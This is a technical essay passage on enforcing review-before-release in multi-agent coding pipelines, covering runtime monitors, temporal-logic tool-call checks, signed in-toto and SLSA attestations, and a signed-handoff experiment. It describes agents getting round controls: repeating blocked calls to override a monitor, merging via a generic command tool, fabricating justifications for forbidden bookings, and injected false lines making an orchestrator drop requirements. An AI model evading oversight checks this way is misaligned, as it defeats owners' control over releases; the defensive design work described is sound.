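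The skipped step was a billing check, but a review stage could fail in the same way. CERT CVE's *CVE-2026-26020* describes the reverse fault in an earlier case, where AutoGPT rejected direct requests to run a disabled block but would still run it as part of a graph. A check inside the block would have covered both routes. For the shop, the equivalent is a check inside the merge tool.

The test also can't detect a review stage that turns an empty reply into a pass, because the job then follows the pass edge. The graph doesn't show which job or version a verdict belongs to, so the merge tool still has to check that. In OctoBot, another project that Chen and colleagues checked, runs shared a storage slot, so an approval could resume the wrong run.

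## Enforcing the order of steps while the pipeline runs

A monitor is a program that receives each event in a job just before it happens and can block events that would break a rule. It can compare the version the reviewer passed with the version the releaser is about to merge. A graph search can't make this comparison because it runs before the job starts, but it covers every path the job could take, while a monitor covers only the path the job actually takes.

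Monitors can't enforce every kind of rule. A monitor can guarantee that nothing goes out unreviewed, but not that every change eventually gets a review.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a job

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is halt the system. Such a monitor has only the trace to go on, which is the sequence of events so far. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Every violation of a safety property shows up in a finite part of the trace, and nothing that happens later can repair it:

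trace σ breaks rule P ⇒ σ has a finite beginning τ such that every trace starting with τ breaks P

A job can stop at any moment. Suppose its trace so far breaks a rule, but a later event might repair the violation. If the monitor lets the job continue, the job may end before that event occurs, but halting it may cut off a run that would have ended in compliance.

"No release without a prior pass" is a safety property because once the releaser has merged an unreviewed version, no later event can undo the violation, not even a favourable review. The violation occurs at the merge, so the monitor can prevent it by blocking the merge.

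The rule "every submitted version eventually gets a review" is a liveness property, not a safety property, meaning that any finite trace can still continue in a way that satisfies it. If the coder submits a version at 10:00 and nobody has reviewed it by noon, the review could still happen later, and this remains true however long the wait. Halting the pipeline would only ensure that the review never happens.

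Schneider describes a company whose customers pay in advance. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the company from doing anything except delivering the service, but the company can still keep the money and do nothing. Similarly, the shop's monitor can block every merge until a review happens, but it can't make a reviewer return a verdict. A merge tool that refuses every version satisfies the gate property, so the builder needs other means to make sure work gets done.

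Monitors also can't enforce rules that compare one run with another. "Outside text never influences the verdict" is such a rule, because testing it requires knowing what the verdict would have been with different text. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule about single runs, such as barring the reviewer from any file that contains outside text, which would also prevent many harmless reviews.

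Schneider found that a monitor that can either halt the system or report an error can enforce exactly the same rules as one that can only halt it. The merge tool can therefore refuse a bad merge and let the agents carry on, which is less drastic than halting the whole pipeline.

### Holding actions back and adding new ones

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a stronger kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress an action or insert one of its own. It can also report an action as done while holding it back, then carry out all the held actions once the whole sequence turns out to be valid. Databases handle unfinished transactions in much the same way.

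An edit automaton can enforce some liveness properties, such as "a run that does anything must eventually perform an audit". It enforces this rule by holding back every action until the audit happens. If the audit never happens, nothing takes effect. This still counts as enforcement under Ligatti and colleagues' definition, which requires that whatever takes effect obeys the rule and that runs which already obey it go through unchanged.

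A pull request gives the shop something similar, because the coder's edits don't reach the main code until the merge. But the method works only if there are moments when everything done so far is valid, and overlapping work can prevent them. Ligatti and colleagues show this with a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. If the program always opens the next resource before closing the last one, at least one is always open. An edit automaton can enforce the rule for a single resource, but not for two or more.

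The shop would have the same problem if the coder always submitted a new change before the reviewer had finished the previous one, because a monitor that waited until no reviews were pending might wait forever. Judging each version separately avoids this, since each version's release then depends only on its own verdict.

The monitor can also use its power to insert actions. If a version arrives without a verdict, the monitor could call the reviewer itself, but it shouldn't insert a passing verdict, because the verdict has to come from the reviewer. Ligatti and colleagues also point out that a monitor can't hold back an action whose result comes from outside. For example, it can't simulate sending an email if the agent has to react to the reply, or simulate a payment if the agent's next step depends on the bank's answer.

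### Events that a monitor can observe but not block

Some safety properties are unenforceable because the monitor can't block the event that breaks them. Schneider noticed this with time limits. A monitor can enforce a limit on the number of steps by blocking further steps, but it can't enforce a limit on elapsed time this way because it can't stop time from passing.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turns this observation into a general test. It divides actions into those a monitor can block and those it can only observe, such as a clock tick or an administrator changing someone's permissions. A rule is enforceable only if every violation ends with an action the monitor can block.

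Basin and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this by counting ticks and refusing logins until three have passed. Another of their rules, which requires a delivery within three time units of a request, can't be enforced this way. If three ticks pass without a delivery, the rule still holds, but a fourth tick breaks it, and the monitor cannot prevent that tick. They also show that for rules written as finite automata, a program can decide whether a rule is enforceable and, if it is, build the monitor.

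The test gives these answers for the shop:

| Rule | Event that completes a violation | Can the merge tool enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| No merge without a pass for that version | The merge | Yes |
| No merge more than eight hours after the pass | The merge | Yes |
| A verdict within eight hours of submission | A clock tick | No, but it can raise an alarm |
| No copying of files straight to the servers | The copying | Only if the copying has to go through the tool |

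Of the two eight-hour rules, only the expiry rule is enforceable. An owner who wants prompt reviews has to get them another way, such as by having a second reviewer on call.

### An automaton for the shop's releases

The monitor for the review rule can be a small automaton like the one that checked the workflow graph, except that it now runs alongside the job. It has two states, Unreviewed and Passed, and it keeps a separate state for each proposed change:

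```
start:               state = Unreviewed
new version v:       current = v
                     state = Unreviewed
pass for v from r:   if v = current, r is authorised
                     and r wrote no part of v:
                         state = Passed
fail or withdrawal:  state = Unreviewed
merge of v:          if v = current and state = Passed:
                         allow
                     otherwise:
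                         refuse
```

Any edit creates a new version and returns the change to Unreviewed. Here are two traces for the address change, one valid and one invalid:

| Event in the valid trace | State or result | Event in the invalid trace | State or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder submits version 1 | Unreviewed | Coder submits version 1 | Unreviewed |
| Reviewer passes version 1 | Passed | Reviewer passes version 1 | Passed |
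| Coder edits a label, making version 2 | Unreviewed | Coder edits a label, making version 2 | Unreviewed |
| Reviewer passes version 2 | Passed | Releaser tries to merge version 2 | Refused |
| Releaser merges version 2 | Allowed | | |

The test "v = current" matters because the coder can submit a new version during a review. Suppose the reviewer starts reading version 1 at 10:05, the coder submits version 2 at 10:09, and the pass for version 1 arrives at 10:10. An automaton that reacted to any pass would move to Passed, and the releaser could merge version 2, which nobody has reviewed. With the test, the late pass has no effect.

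This protection can fail if the tool checks the state and then merges "the latest version" as a separate operation, because an edit can arrive in between. The tool has to merge the exact version it checked. The protection can also fail if the monitor crashes and loses its records, so every change then has to start again as Unreviewed. Some reviews will be repeated, but the gate will block each change until it has been reviewed.

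If the shop has several reviewers, it can run one automaton for each and allow a merge only when every automaton allows it. Schneider showed that monitors combined this way enforce all of their rules. Using a separate automaton for each reviewer keeps each one small enough to test completely.

### Three recent designs

Three designs from 2026 enforce an order of steps in agent systems. In *LLM-as-Code* (Qi and colleagues), an ordinary program runs the steps and calls the model only for judgements. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez) lets the model choose its steps but checks each tool call against rules about the trace. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues) also blocks calls, and it tells the agent what to do instead.

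| | LLM-as-Code | AgentLTL | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step | The program | The model | The model |
| An agent tries to merge an unreviewed version | The design adds no check, so the agent must not have a merge tool | The monitor blocks the call, but one setting lets an immediate repeat through | The monitor blocks the call and suggests calling the reviewer |
| Nobody has called the reviewer | The program calls it | The omission shows up when the job ends | The agent gets reminders and can't end the job until it reaches a limit |

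None of the three papers tested a review stage in a multi-agent pipeline. Their results show how agents respond to enforced procedures in general.

#### LLM-as-Code

In this design, the builder writes each use of the model as a function, with a description of the task and fixed types for its inputs and output. When the program calls the function, the software turns the description into a prompt, sends it to the model and converts the reply to the declared type. Loops, branches and limits are ordinary code. The model can still influence the route, for example by choosing the next stage, but only from the branches written into the program.

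Qi and colleagues let the model use any tool the task needs within each call, so the coder and the reviewer still can't be given a tool or login that allows merging.

The design also keeps prompts short in long jobs, because a running call receives the full context of the calls that led to it but only a summary of calls that have finished. A summary can weaken a verdict, as in the handoff experiments described earlier, so the program should keep the reviewer's actual return value and test that instead of the summary.

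Qi and colleagues used three domains of the OSWorld benchmark to test an agent that operates a computer through its screen. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model and a limit of 15 steps, the agent completed 93.5% of the browser tasks, 80.0% of the tasks involving several applications and 100% of the operating-system tasks. Sonnet 4.6 on its own, with up to 100 steps, scored 78.5%, 60.2% and 91.7%.

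The paper also reports an overall score of 86.8%, against 80.4% for the best competitor, Holo3. The two scores don't seem comparable, because no single weighting of the three domains produces both. The results by domain are better evidence that program control didn't lower this agent's success rate. They don't show that program control caused the gain, since the two agents may differ in other ways, and the paper didn't measure whether either one skipped required steps.

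The system can rewrite its own functions when their tests fail, and it adopts any new version that passes. If the tests check only the finished product, a rewritten function that no longer calls the reviewer could pass all of them. The shop should either exclude the release code from this process or send every rewrite through the gate.

#### AgentLTL

AgentLTL records each tool call with its name, arguments, result and position in the trace. The builder writes rules in a form of temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. The shop's rule, for every version v, would be:

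¬release(v) W pass(v)

The symbol ¬ means "not", and W ("weak until") means the left side must hold until the right side happens, or forever if it never does. Because the rule names the version, each edit creates a version with its own copy of the rule and no pass yet, so nothing needs to be reset.

Before each call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the trace and checks whether it would make any rule impossible to satisfy. If so, the monitor blocks the call. It can't detect a violation of a rule such as "the agent eventually calls the reviewer" until the job ends, for the reason Schneider gave.

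Elkoussy and Perez tested two responses to a violation. Under "block-and-warn", the monitor blocks the call and warns the agent, which can then try something else. If the agent's next call is identical, the monitor treats it as a deliberate override and lets it through. Under "soft-block", the monitor ends the run after repeated violations of the same rule. The tests covered seven open-weight models and 12 kinds of procedure, such as fetching a list of numbers, processing odd and even ones with different tools, and adding up the results. The correct sequences had 2 to 50 calls, and each model made 360 runs in each setting. The compliance score is the share of rules that a run satisfied, weighted by importance.

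| Model | Compliance: no enforcement | Block-and-warn | Correct answers: no enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 61.7% | 71.7% | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.9% | 96.1% | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 87.4% | 82.9% | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.6% | 86.7% | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 90.9% | 89.6% | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
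| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.5% | 82.3% | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.1% | 89.1% | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models but lowered accuracy for five of the seven, which contradicts Elkoussy and Perez's statement that it helps most models on both measures. Average accuracy rose by 2 percentage points, entirely because of gains by Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek V4 Pro had mostly been reaching correct answers through sequences that broke the rules, and its accuracy fell 23 points under enforcement. Soft-block lowered accuracy for every model because it ends runs that might have recovered.

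Enforcement also took extra work. Under block-and-warn, DeepSeek V4 Flash made about six more calls per run and Gemma 4 26B about ten more.

Block-and-warn is unsuitable for a release step because the agent can override the block by repeating the call. Across all the models, the monitor intervened about 135,000 times, and the agent repeated the blocked call in 3,224 cases. That is only 2.4%, but for the shop each one could be an unreviewed merge. AgentLTL also defines a "hard stop" that allows no override, but the experiments didn't use it.

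Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score as a reward to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. On the full benchmark, the model's correct answers rose from 13% to 57% and its compliance from 56% to 78%. This training could reduce how often a gate has to block a merge, but it doesn't replace the gate.

#### MENTOR

MENTOR comes from the researchers who built the MANTRA benchmark. It uses language models to translate a written manual into formal rules. One model writes the rules, and another writes sample traces and labels each as compliant or not. A program compares the labels with what the rules imply, and the models work through the disagreements. MENTOR does this once per manual.

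Another program then treats the job as a game in which the agent chooses each call and its surroundings determine the result. The program marks a call as unsafe if the call breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable. It marks a call as progressing if the call helps to meet an open duty, which is something the agent still has to do before it finishes.

Looking ahead helps when an allowed step leads to a dead end. Suppose the shop has only one authorised reviewer, and that reviewer is about to fix a bug in the code it is reviewing. The two-state automaton would allow the edit and then refuse every attempt to merge the result, because nobody else is authorised to approve it. A monitor that looks ahead could block the edit and suggest returning the work to the coder.

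While the job runs, MENTOR checks each call's arguments as well as its place in the order. A small language model, the labeler, first converts any free text into fixed labels. If MENTOR blocks a call, it sends the agent the relevant sentence from the manual and suggests an allowed call. In one travel-booking task, agents without MENTOR often invented an urgent reason to justify a business-class ticket. MENTOR blocked the business-class request and suggested the same flight in economy.

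Checking arguments matters because an agent can call a tool at the right time but pass it the wrong values. In one set of hospital tasks, agents had to look up details such as a patient's insurance status and pass them to a registration tool. The benchmark didn't check the values the agents passed on. In 68% of the Qwen3 runs it scored as successful, some values didn't match the lookups, compared with none of the runs with MENTOR.

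Anand and colleagues ran each task in four MANTRA domains five times and counted the tasks in which all five runs passed the compliance tests:

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini: without MENTOR | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5: without MENTOR | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Treating patients | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

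Compliance improved in all eight comparisons, though Haiku's gain in retail is well within the margin of error. Some small models gained far more. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 0% to 76% on banking tasks from another benchmark.

MENTOR mainly made the agents more consistent. The share of tasks that an agent completed at least once in five attempts fell in five of the eight comparisons, in the worst case from 95% to 86%. Differences of this size could be due to chance, but a wrong rule would also lower this share, because it blocks the correct route on every attempt.

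Anand and colleagues call the delay per tool call negligible, but agents often made more calls. In the retail domain, Qwen3.6 proposed 10.1 calls per task instead of 5.9, so a task took roughly eight minutes instead of five. Some of the extra calls were probably required steps the agent would otherwise have skipped. The more expensive of the two labelers cost 0.3 to 1.2 cents per task.

### Rules that don't match what the builder meant

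A monitor enforces a rule as written, including any errors made in translating it from prose. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between their rules and the sample traces is evidence of a good translation but not proof. The choice of translating model made a large difference. In the operations domain, Qwen3 passed all three attempts on 64% of tasks when Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules, and on 34% when Qwen3.8 wrote them.

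The labeler can also make mistakes. With GPT-4.1 as the labeler, Qwen3 passed all three attempts on 80% of the patient-treatment tasks. With any of five untrained open-weight labelers, it did so on at most 7%. Errors like these show up as failed tasks, but a rule that is too loose causes no failures, so it can go unnoticed for much longer.

Even a rule written directly in logic can be too loose. AgentLTL has a ready-made rule called `Before`, which compares only the first call to each tool. If the reviewer runs on version 1 and the coder then produces version 2, a `Before` rule that requires review before merge is still satisfied, although nobody reviewed version 2. To prevent this, the builder has to write a rule that includes the version and the result.

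The review rule is easier to get right than a long manual. A person can write it in a few lines, and it needs no labeler if versions, reviewers and verdicts are fixed fields. Schneider recommends testing a formal rule by working out its consequences and running it on sample cases. The shop's samples should include a merge after a late pass for an older version, a merge after the reviewer has edited the code, and a merge after a withdrawn pass. The monitor should refuse all three and allow the valid trace.

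### Calls that never reach the monitor

Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if the monitor recognises every way to send one, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target". AgentLTL and MENTOR check an agent's tool calls. If the shop's coder has a tool that runs any command, it can use that tool to merge. The monitor will then record "run command" rather than "merge", so the rule about merges won't apply.

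Putting the automaton inside the merge tool that holds the release credential is safer than listing the dangerous commands, because every attempt to merge then reaches the automaton. A list is unreliable because a script can contain the same command under another name. Schneider notes that when all the relevant events occur in one component, the builder has to trust only that component, and the monitor needs to communicate less with the rest of the system.

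The automaton's records need the same protection from the agents as the merge rules.

### Jobs that get stuck

An agent that can't proceed may keep trying the same thing. Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with DynaGuard, which uses a language model to judge each call. In one airline task, DynaGuard blocked nearly every call for the rest of the run, including simple lookups, because it wrongly judged that the agent needed the user's confirmation. In the operations domain, adding DynaGuard lowered the success rate of all four open-weight agents. Qwen3's rate fell from 62% to 34%. AgentSpec, which uses fixed rules, blocked the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and five runs ended with no flight booked.

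Suggesting a permitted call helps, but not every agent takes the suggestion. Llama 3.1 8B once ignored advice to check the food supplies and kept trying to give a patient milk. For such models, MENTOR has a stronger version that prevents them from writing a blocked tool's name. This version requires access to the model's inner workings, so it can't be used with models available only as an online service.

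MENTOR also limits how long it holds an agent to its duties. In the MANTRA tests, after 25 calls it let agents end a job even if duties remained open. This preserves the gate property as long as ending a job doesn't release anything.

Rules that are reasonable individually can together block every release. Suppose the security reviewer accepts only versions that have run on the test server, and the test server accepts only versions that the security reviewer has passed. No version can then be released, even though each monitor works correctly. The builder can check for this fault before the first job by searching the workflow graph, combined with all the automata, for at least one path that ends in a permitted merge.

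A refusal can also come too late. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a job partway through a procedure can leave a system in an inconsistent state. If the shop's releaser updates the customer database and is then refused permission to merge the matching code, the old code keeps running on the updated database. The check therefore has to come before the first step that is hard to undo, and the builder should treat the update and the merge as a single release.

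### Losing the freedom to choose a better order

The fall in correct answers under AgentLTL suggests that enforcement can stop a capable model from using a method that works. But the rules in that benchmark covered nearly everything the agent did, including which tools it called, how often and in what order. The review automaton restricts only the merge, so it should reduce correct answers much less, although none of the three papers measured the effect of a single rule.

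MENTOR also lets agents make any safe call, even one that brings the job no closer to completion. LLM-as-Code is stricter because the program fixes which branches exist, but Qi and colleagues argue that flexibility remains inside each call.

Fixed rules can also be too rigid. Elkoussy and Perez note that AgentLTL's rules can't adapt during a job, for example when a result makes a later step unnecessary. If the shop wants to exempt help pages from the security review, it has to write that condition into the rule in advance. An agent that finds the rule too strict can ask a person to change it, but can't make an exception for itself.

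## Signed records that tie a review to an exact version

The merge tool looks up who passed a version to determine whether to release it, so anyone who can edit the stored verdicts can forge a pass. A server that receives code by another route may also have no verdicts to look up. Signing each record makes forgery much harder and lets any server check the records itself.

### Hashes and signatures

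A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash identifies an exact version, unlike a name such as "the address change".

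To create a digital signature, the signer signs a message with a private key that they keep secret. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact message. If a reviewer signs a statement containing the hash of version 2 and the verdict "pass", they create an attestation, which is a signed statement that a named party performed a given step on a given version.

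### A chain of records for the address change

Suppose each of the shop's agents has its own key. Each stage signs a record containing the hashes of what it received and what it produced, shortened here to four characters:

| Step | Received | Produced | Signed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Manager's request (41d0) | Task list (e82b) | Planner's key |
| Code | Task list (e82b) | Version 2 (7c3e) | Coder's key |
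| Review | Version 2 (7c3e) | Verdict "pass" (19fc) | Reviewer's key |

The shop's owner signs a layout, a file that lists the required steps, the keys that may sign for each one, and how the steps must connect. Just before merging, the merge tool runs these checks and refuses if any of them fails:

```
layout:   the owner's signature is valid
          and the layout hasn't expired
records:  every required step has a record, signed with
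          a key that the layout allows for that step
links:    each step received what the previous step produced
version:  the files about to ship have the same hash
          as the version in the review record
verdict:  the reviewer's signed verdict is "pass"
```

If the orchestrator never calls the reviewer, the review step has no record. If the coder edits a label after the review, the files have the hash b90a, but the review record contains 7c3e. The coder can sign a new record for b90a, but it can't alter the reviewer's record, so only another review can repair the chain of records. If the planner signs a review record with its own key, the signature is valid, but the layout doesn't allow that key for the review step. If the planner also puts the reviewer's name on that record, the signature doesn't match the reviewer's public key.

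Signatures reveal edits but not deletions. A deleted pass only blocks the merge, but anyone who deletes a signed withdrawal leaves a valid pass behind. The merge tool therefore needs a protected list of withdrawn verdicts and must block the merge if it can't read that list.

### in-toto

Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *In-Toto*, presented an open-source framework for building such chains and applied it to 30 past compromises of software supply chains. The framework calls a signed record of a step a "link" and whoever performs the step, a person or a script, a "functionary". A layout connects the steps with rules about files. The shop's review step could have these two:

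```
MATCH * WITH PRODUCTS FROM code
DISALLOW *
```

The first rule accepts every file that is identical to one the coder produced, and the second rejects all others. in-toto's *Getting started* recommends ending most steps with the second rule because the framework allows any file that no rule forbids. Without that rule, a file that differs from the coder's version would pass the check. The recording tool also includes only the files that the builder lists, so a reviewer could sign a valid link that contains no version. The builder can add a REQUIRE rule to reject such links.

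A link shows that a step ran, even if the review ended in "fail". To check the verdict, the layout needs an inspection, which is a command that runs during verification. The shop's inspection would open the verdict file and reject anything except "pass".

in-toto (2023), version 1.0 of the specification, excludes several threats. It assumes that no two developers collude. It doesn't judge layouts, so an owner can sign one that requires no review. It compares the contents of files but not their permissions, so a change in who may run a file can go unnoticed.

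The framework also can't stop someone from presenting an old layout that hasn't expired. The shop wrote its first layout before it had a reviewer. That layout would accept an unreviewed version, and it still carries the owner's genuine signature. Short expiry dates limit this problem. The specification recommends distributing layouts through The Update Framework, a system for delivering software updates securely.

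### SLSA's requirements for source code

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open standard that grades how well a project protects its software. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels for source code:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The project keeps its code in a version control system |
| 2 | The system preserves the history and issues a record of how each version came about |
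| 3 | The system enforces the project's own rules and publishes evidence of this |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch |

Level 4 resembles the gate property. Approvals must apply to the final version, so edits made during a review must also be reviewed. An approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another, except in well-understood cases such as creating a release branch.

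But SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. A change submitted by a trusted person needs approval from one other trusted person, and any other change needs approval from two. Because the shop's coder is an AI, its changes would need two human reviewers, and the AI reviewer's approval wouldn't count. The shop can therefore satisfy the gate property without reaching level 4.

SLSA allows exceptions to two-party review for a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates outside packages, if no single party can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent whose instructions one employee can edit probably doesn't qualify. The shop could instead stay at level 3 and publish its own claim under a name beginning with `ORG_SOURCE_`, a prefix SLSA reserves for this purpose. It might use `ORG_SOURCE_AGENT_REVIEWED` and explain what it means.

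The standard also covers brief suspensions of a rule. If a project adds a version while a rule is suspended, it can claim continuous enforcement only from a later version onward. Under this requirement, Bashi AI's ten-second suspension would have broken the continuity of its approval rule.

### Records for coding and review agents

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, apply in-toto's format to agents. Their design for the software company JFrog uses a program outside the agent's control to log the agent's prompts, tool calls and replies. When the work results in a commit (a saved version of the code), the program signs a statement containing the commit's hash, the model and software used, the person accountable, and the hash of each log. A review agent's work gets a separate statement, with a result such as "APPROVED". Before a merge or deployment, a gate checks the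 signer, the commit and the logs, and blocks the release if anything is missing.

The statement must name an owner, but the field for human reviewers is optional, so a valid statement can describe a change that nobody reviewed. The shop's gate would also have to require a review statement for the same commit.

A commit hash covers the author, the time and the preceding commit, among other details, as well as the code. Moving an approved change onto newer code therefore gives it a hash that doesn't match the one in the review record, even if the change itself is the same. Kainan and Hershman recommend that the evidence for coding work identify the commit that reaches the main branch. A gate that runs before the merge needs the record earlier, so the shop should create the final commit, have the reviewer approve it, and then merge it without rewriting it.

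Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, asks what each kind of record is entitled to prove. For a passing record e, the trusted claims are

TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e))

where properties(e) is what the record claims and Cap(source(e)) is what a protected list allows its source to establish. A test program may establish that the tests passed but not that a person approved the release. If its record claims both, Koch's strict version rejects the whole record. One passing record also can't cancel out a failing one for the same claim.

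Koch adds a final check immediately before release. It covers the version, the policy in force, the approver's current authority, and whether anyone has already used a single-use approval.

*Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) proposes that a wrapper sign a receipt every time an agent calls a tool or edits a file, and that the system reject any action without one. These receipts could extend the evidence to releases other than merges, but only if the agent cannot act outside the wrapper.

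These designs are interesting mainly for how they define evidence. Kainan and Hershman report no results from operating their design, and Koch has tested only whether software can apply the rules to prepared cases.

### Signing a requirement that is already wrong

The best experimental evidence on signed handoffs comes from *Signed but Not Safe*, a November 2026 study. It covers requirements passed from one agent to another, not review verdicts. An orchestrator reads a request and writes a handoff, two workers propose values for different settings, and a fourth agent, the merger, makes the final decision. Each of the 48 tasks has three settings, two mandatory requirements, some preferences that conflict with the requirements, and a withdrawn rule as a distraction. In one task about access to computer systems, a requirement forbids giving a vendor remote access when another setting has a certain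 value.

#### How the signed handoff works

The orchestrator copies each mandatory requirement word for word from the request and translates it into a formal condition. A program then discards any item whose quotation isn't in the request or whose condition is invalid. It puts the rest into a list called a manifest, adds a task number and a one-time code, and signs the result with a key that no model sees.

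The program checks the signature when the manifest arrives. It then tests the merger's decision against every condition. If the decision breaks one, the merger gets one chance to repair it. If the repair fails, the system does not act.

The researchers compared this method with five others: free text, structured data without a check, structured data with a language model as checker, an unsigned manifest, and a signed manifest built from the correct requirements instead of the orchestrator's version. They tested each under five conditions. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a decision violating a requirement, with the small model Qwen3-8B in every role and 48 runs per cell:

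| Handoff | No interference | A model shortens the handoff | An attacker alters a requirement in transit | A worker gets a false update | The merger gets a false instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| Structured data | 56.2% | 56.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| Structured data, model as checker | 18.8% | 16.7% | 52.1% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Unsigned manifest | 14.6% | 14.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
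| Signed manifest | 14.6% | 14.6% | 0% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Signed manifest, correct requirements | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

#### Accidental loss and tampering

Signing made no difference to violations when nobody tampered with the handoff. The improvement over structured data came from checking the decision, mostly because the system then refused to act. Without interference, 43.8% of runs produced a correct decision with either structured data or a signed manifest, and the signed version refused in another 39.6%. Shortening the handoff can weaken a requirement, as in the earlier experiments on summaries, and it made free text worse. Shortening invalidated only 2.1% of the signed manifests, but the model had been told to preserve their format.

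The signature was essential against tampering, because without it the program enforced the attacker's altered requirement. Signing the manifests made the program reject every altered one, which follows from how signatures work. But the system did no useful work in those runs. It refused to act in 97.9% of them and failed for other reasons in the rest, so an attacker who can alter handoffs can still halt the pipeline.

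#### A program and a model as checkers

To compare the two kinds of checker fairly, the researchers gave a language model the same manifests and decisions as the program. Of 61 decisions that violated a requirement, the program caught 78.7% and the model caught 59.0%. On 28 decisions that violated no requirement, the model's false-alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points higher than the program's. The program tests exactly what the manifest contains, so its misses came from manifests with missing or wrong requirements.

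Using a model to check decisions also helps little if that model reads the altered handoff. With gpt-oss-20b, tampering led to violations in 83.3% of runs with or without this check.

That model and gemma-4-12b rarely broke requirements when given structured data. Without interference, they did so in 2.8% and 8.3% of runs, compared with 11.1% and 16.7% with signed manifests. Signed manifests did worse because the system enforced requirements that the orchestrator had translated incorrectly. The system also completed less work. For gpt-oss-20b, correct decisions fell from 97.2% to 63.9%, mainly because the orchestrator often failed to produce a usable manifest.

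#### What the title warns against

The title refers to errors that enter before the signature. In another experiment, the researchers added one false line to the material that the orchestrator read, such as a claim that a requirement no longer applied. The orchestrator then left out or changed the requirement, and the program signed the result. Every signature was valid, and every violation with a signed manifest came from a manifest that was wrong before signing.

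The researchers then designed a set of checks to run before signing. The most useful one searches the user's request for words such as "must" and "never", and refuses to sign if the manifest doesn't cover a sentence that contains one. They applied these checks to the recorded runs:

| Model | Violations with a signed manifest, no false line | With a false line | With a false line and the new checks | Harmless requests refused by the new checks |
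|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 0% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 0% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 0% | 22.2% |

The last column makes false blocks look more harmful than they were. Of the 22 harmless requests refused with Qwen3-8B, 7 would have ended in a violation and 11 had already ended without a decision, so the checks prevented only 4 correct results. They prevented one with gpt-oss-20b and none with gemma-4-12b.

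The zeros are too optimistic because the false lines followed three fixed templates, and the researchers took some of the checks' word lists from those templates. An attacker who worded the line differently might get through. The study also used small models and artificial tasks, so its percentages don't predict how often a real pipeline would fail.

The same mistake could happen in the shop if the manager asks for address corrections "only before dispatch" and the planner's signed task list omits those words. The reviewer could correctly confirm that the code matches the list, and customers could still redirect parcels already on their way. The reviewer should therefore receive the original request as well as the signed list. A verdict with fixed fields is less prone to this problem because nobody has to translate "pass" and a hash from prose, but a condition written in free text is just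 as prone to it as a requirement.

### Careless reviews, human decisions and shared keys

A signature doesn't prove that the reviewing agent read what it signed. An auditor might be able to use the session logs in Kainan and Hershman's design to find that the reviewer never opened the payment page, but not to confirm that it understood a page it did open. The logs can also be incomplete, since they don't record sessions that bypass the logging program.

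A signature also doesn't show that a person made the decision, because software can use a person's key just as it can submit approvals through a shared account. The manager could keep her key on a device that signs only when she presses a button. This would make it much harder for an agent to sign without her, but she could still press the button without reading the change.

Similarly, two valid signatures don't prove that two parties acted. in-toto identifies a functionary by its key, so if the coder can use the reviewer's key, the merge tool sees a reviewer and an author who look separate. Koch suggests recording how independent each reviewer is, in five classes:

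- **Self-check:** the same agent, with the same context.
- **Separate context:** a fresh session that hasn't seen the author's reasoning.
- **Separate role:** a reviewer with its own protected requirements and tests.
- **Separate authority:** a verified party that can't change the work, the rules or the criteria.
- **Separate organisation:** a qualified outside person or team.

A second call to a language model doesn't qualify for the last two classes just because it uses a different model or prompt. Someone has to check the permissions behind the key. More generally, *AI Identity* (2026) points out that records of an agent's origin can't show why it acts as it does or whether it follows the user's intent.

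### Keeping keys away from agents

In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of open-source tools for web developers. The malicious versions had valid attestations. According to SLSA (2026), the attackers ran their own code inside the project's automated release process, where it could reach the identity used for signing. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and release workflow, so a check for those would have passed.

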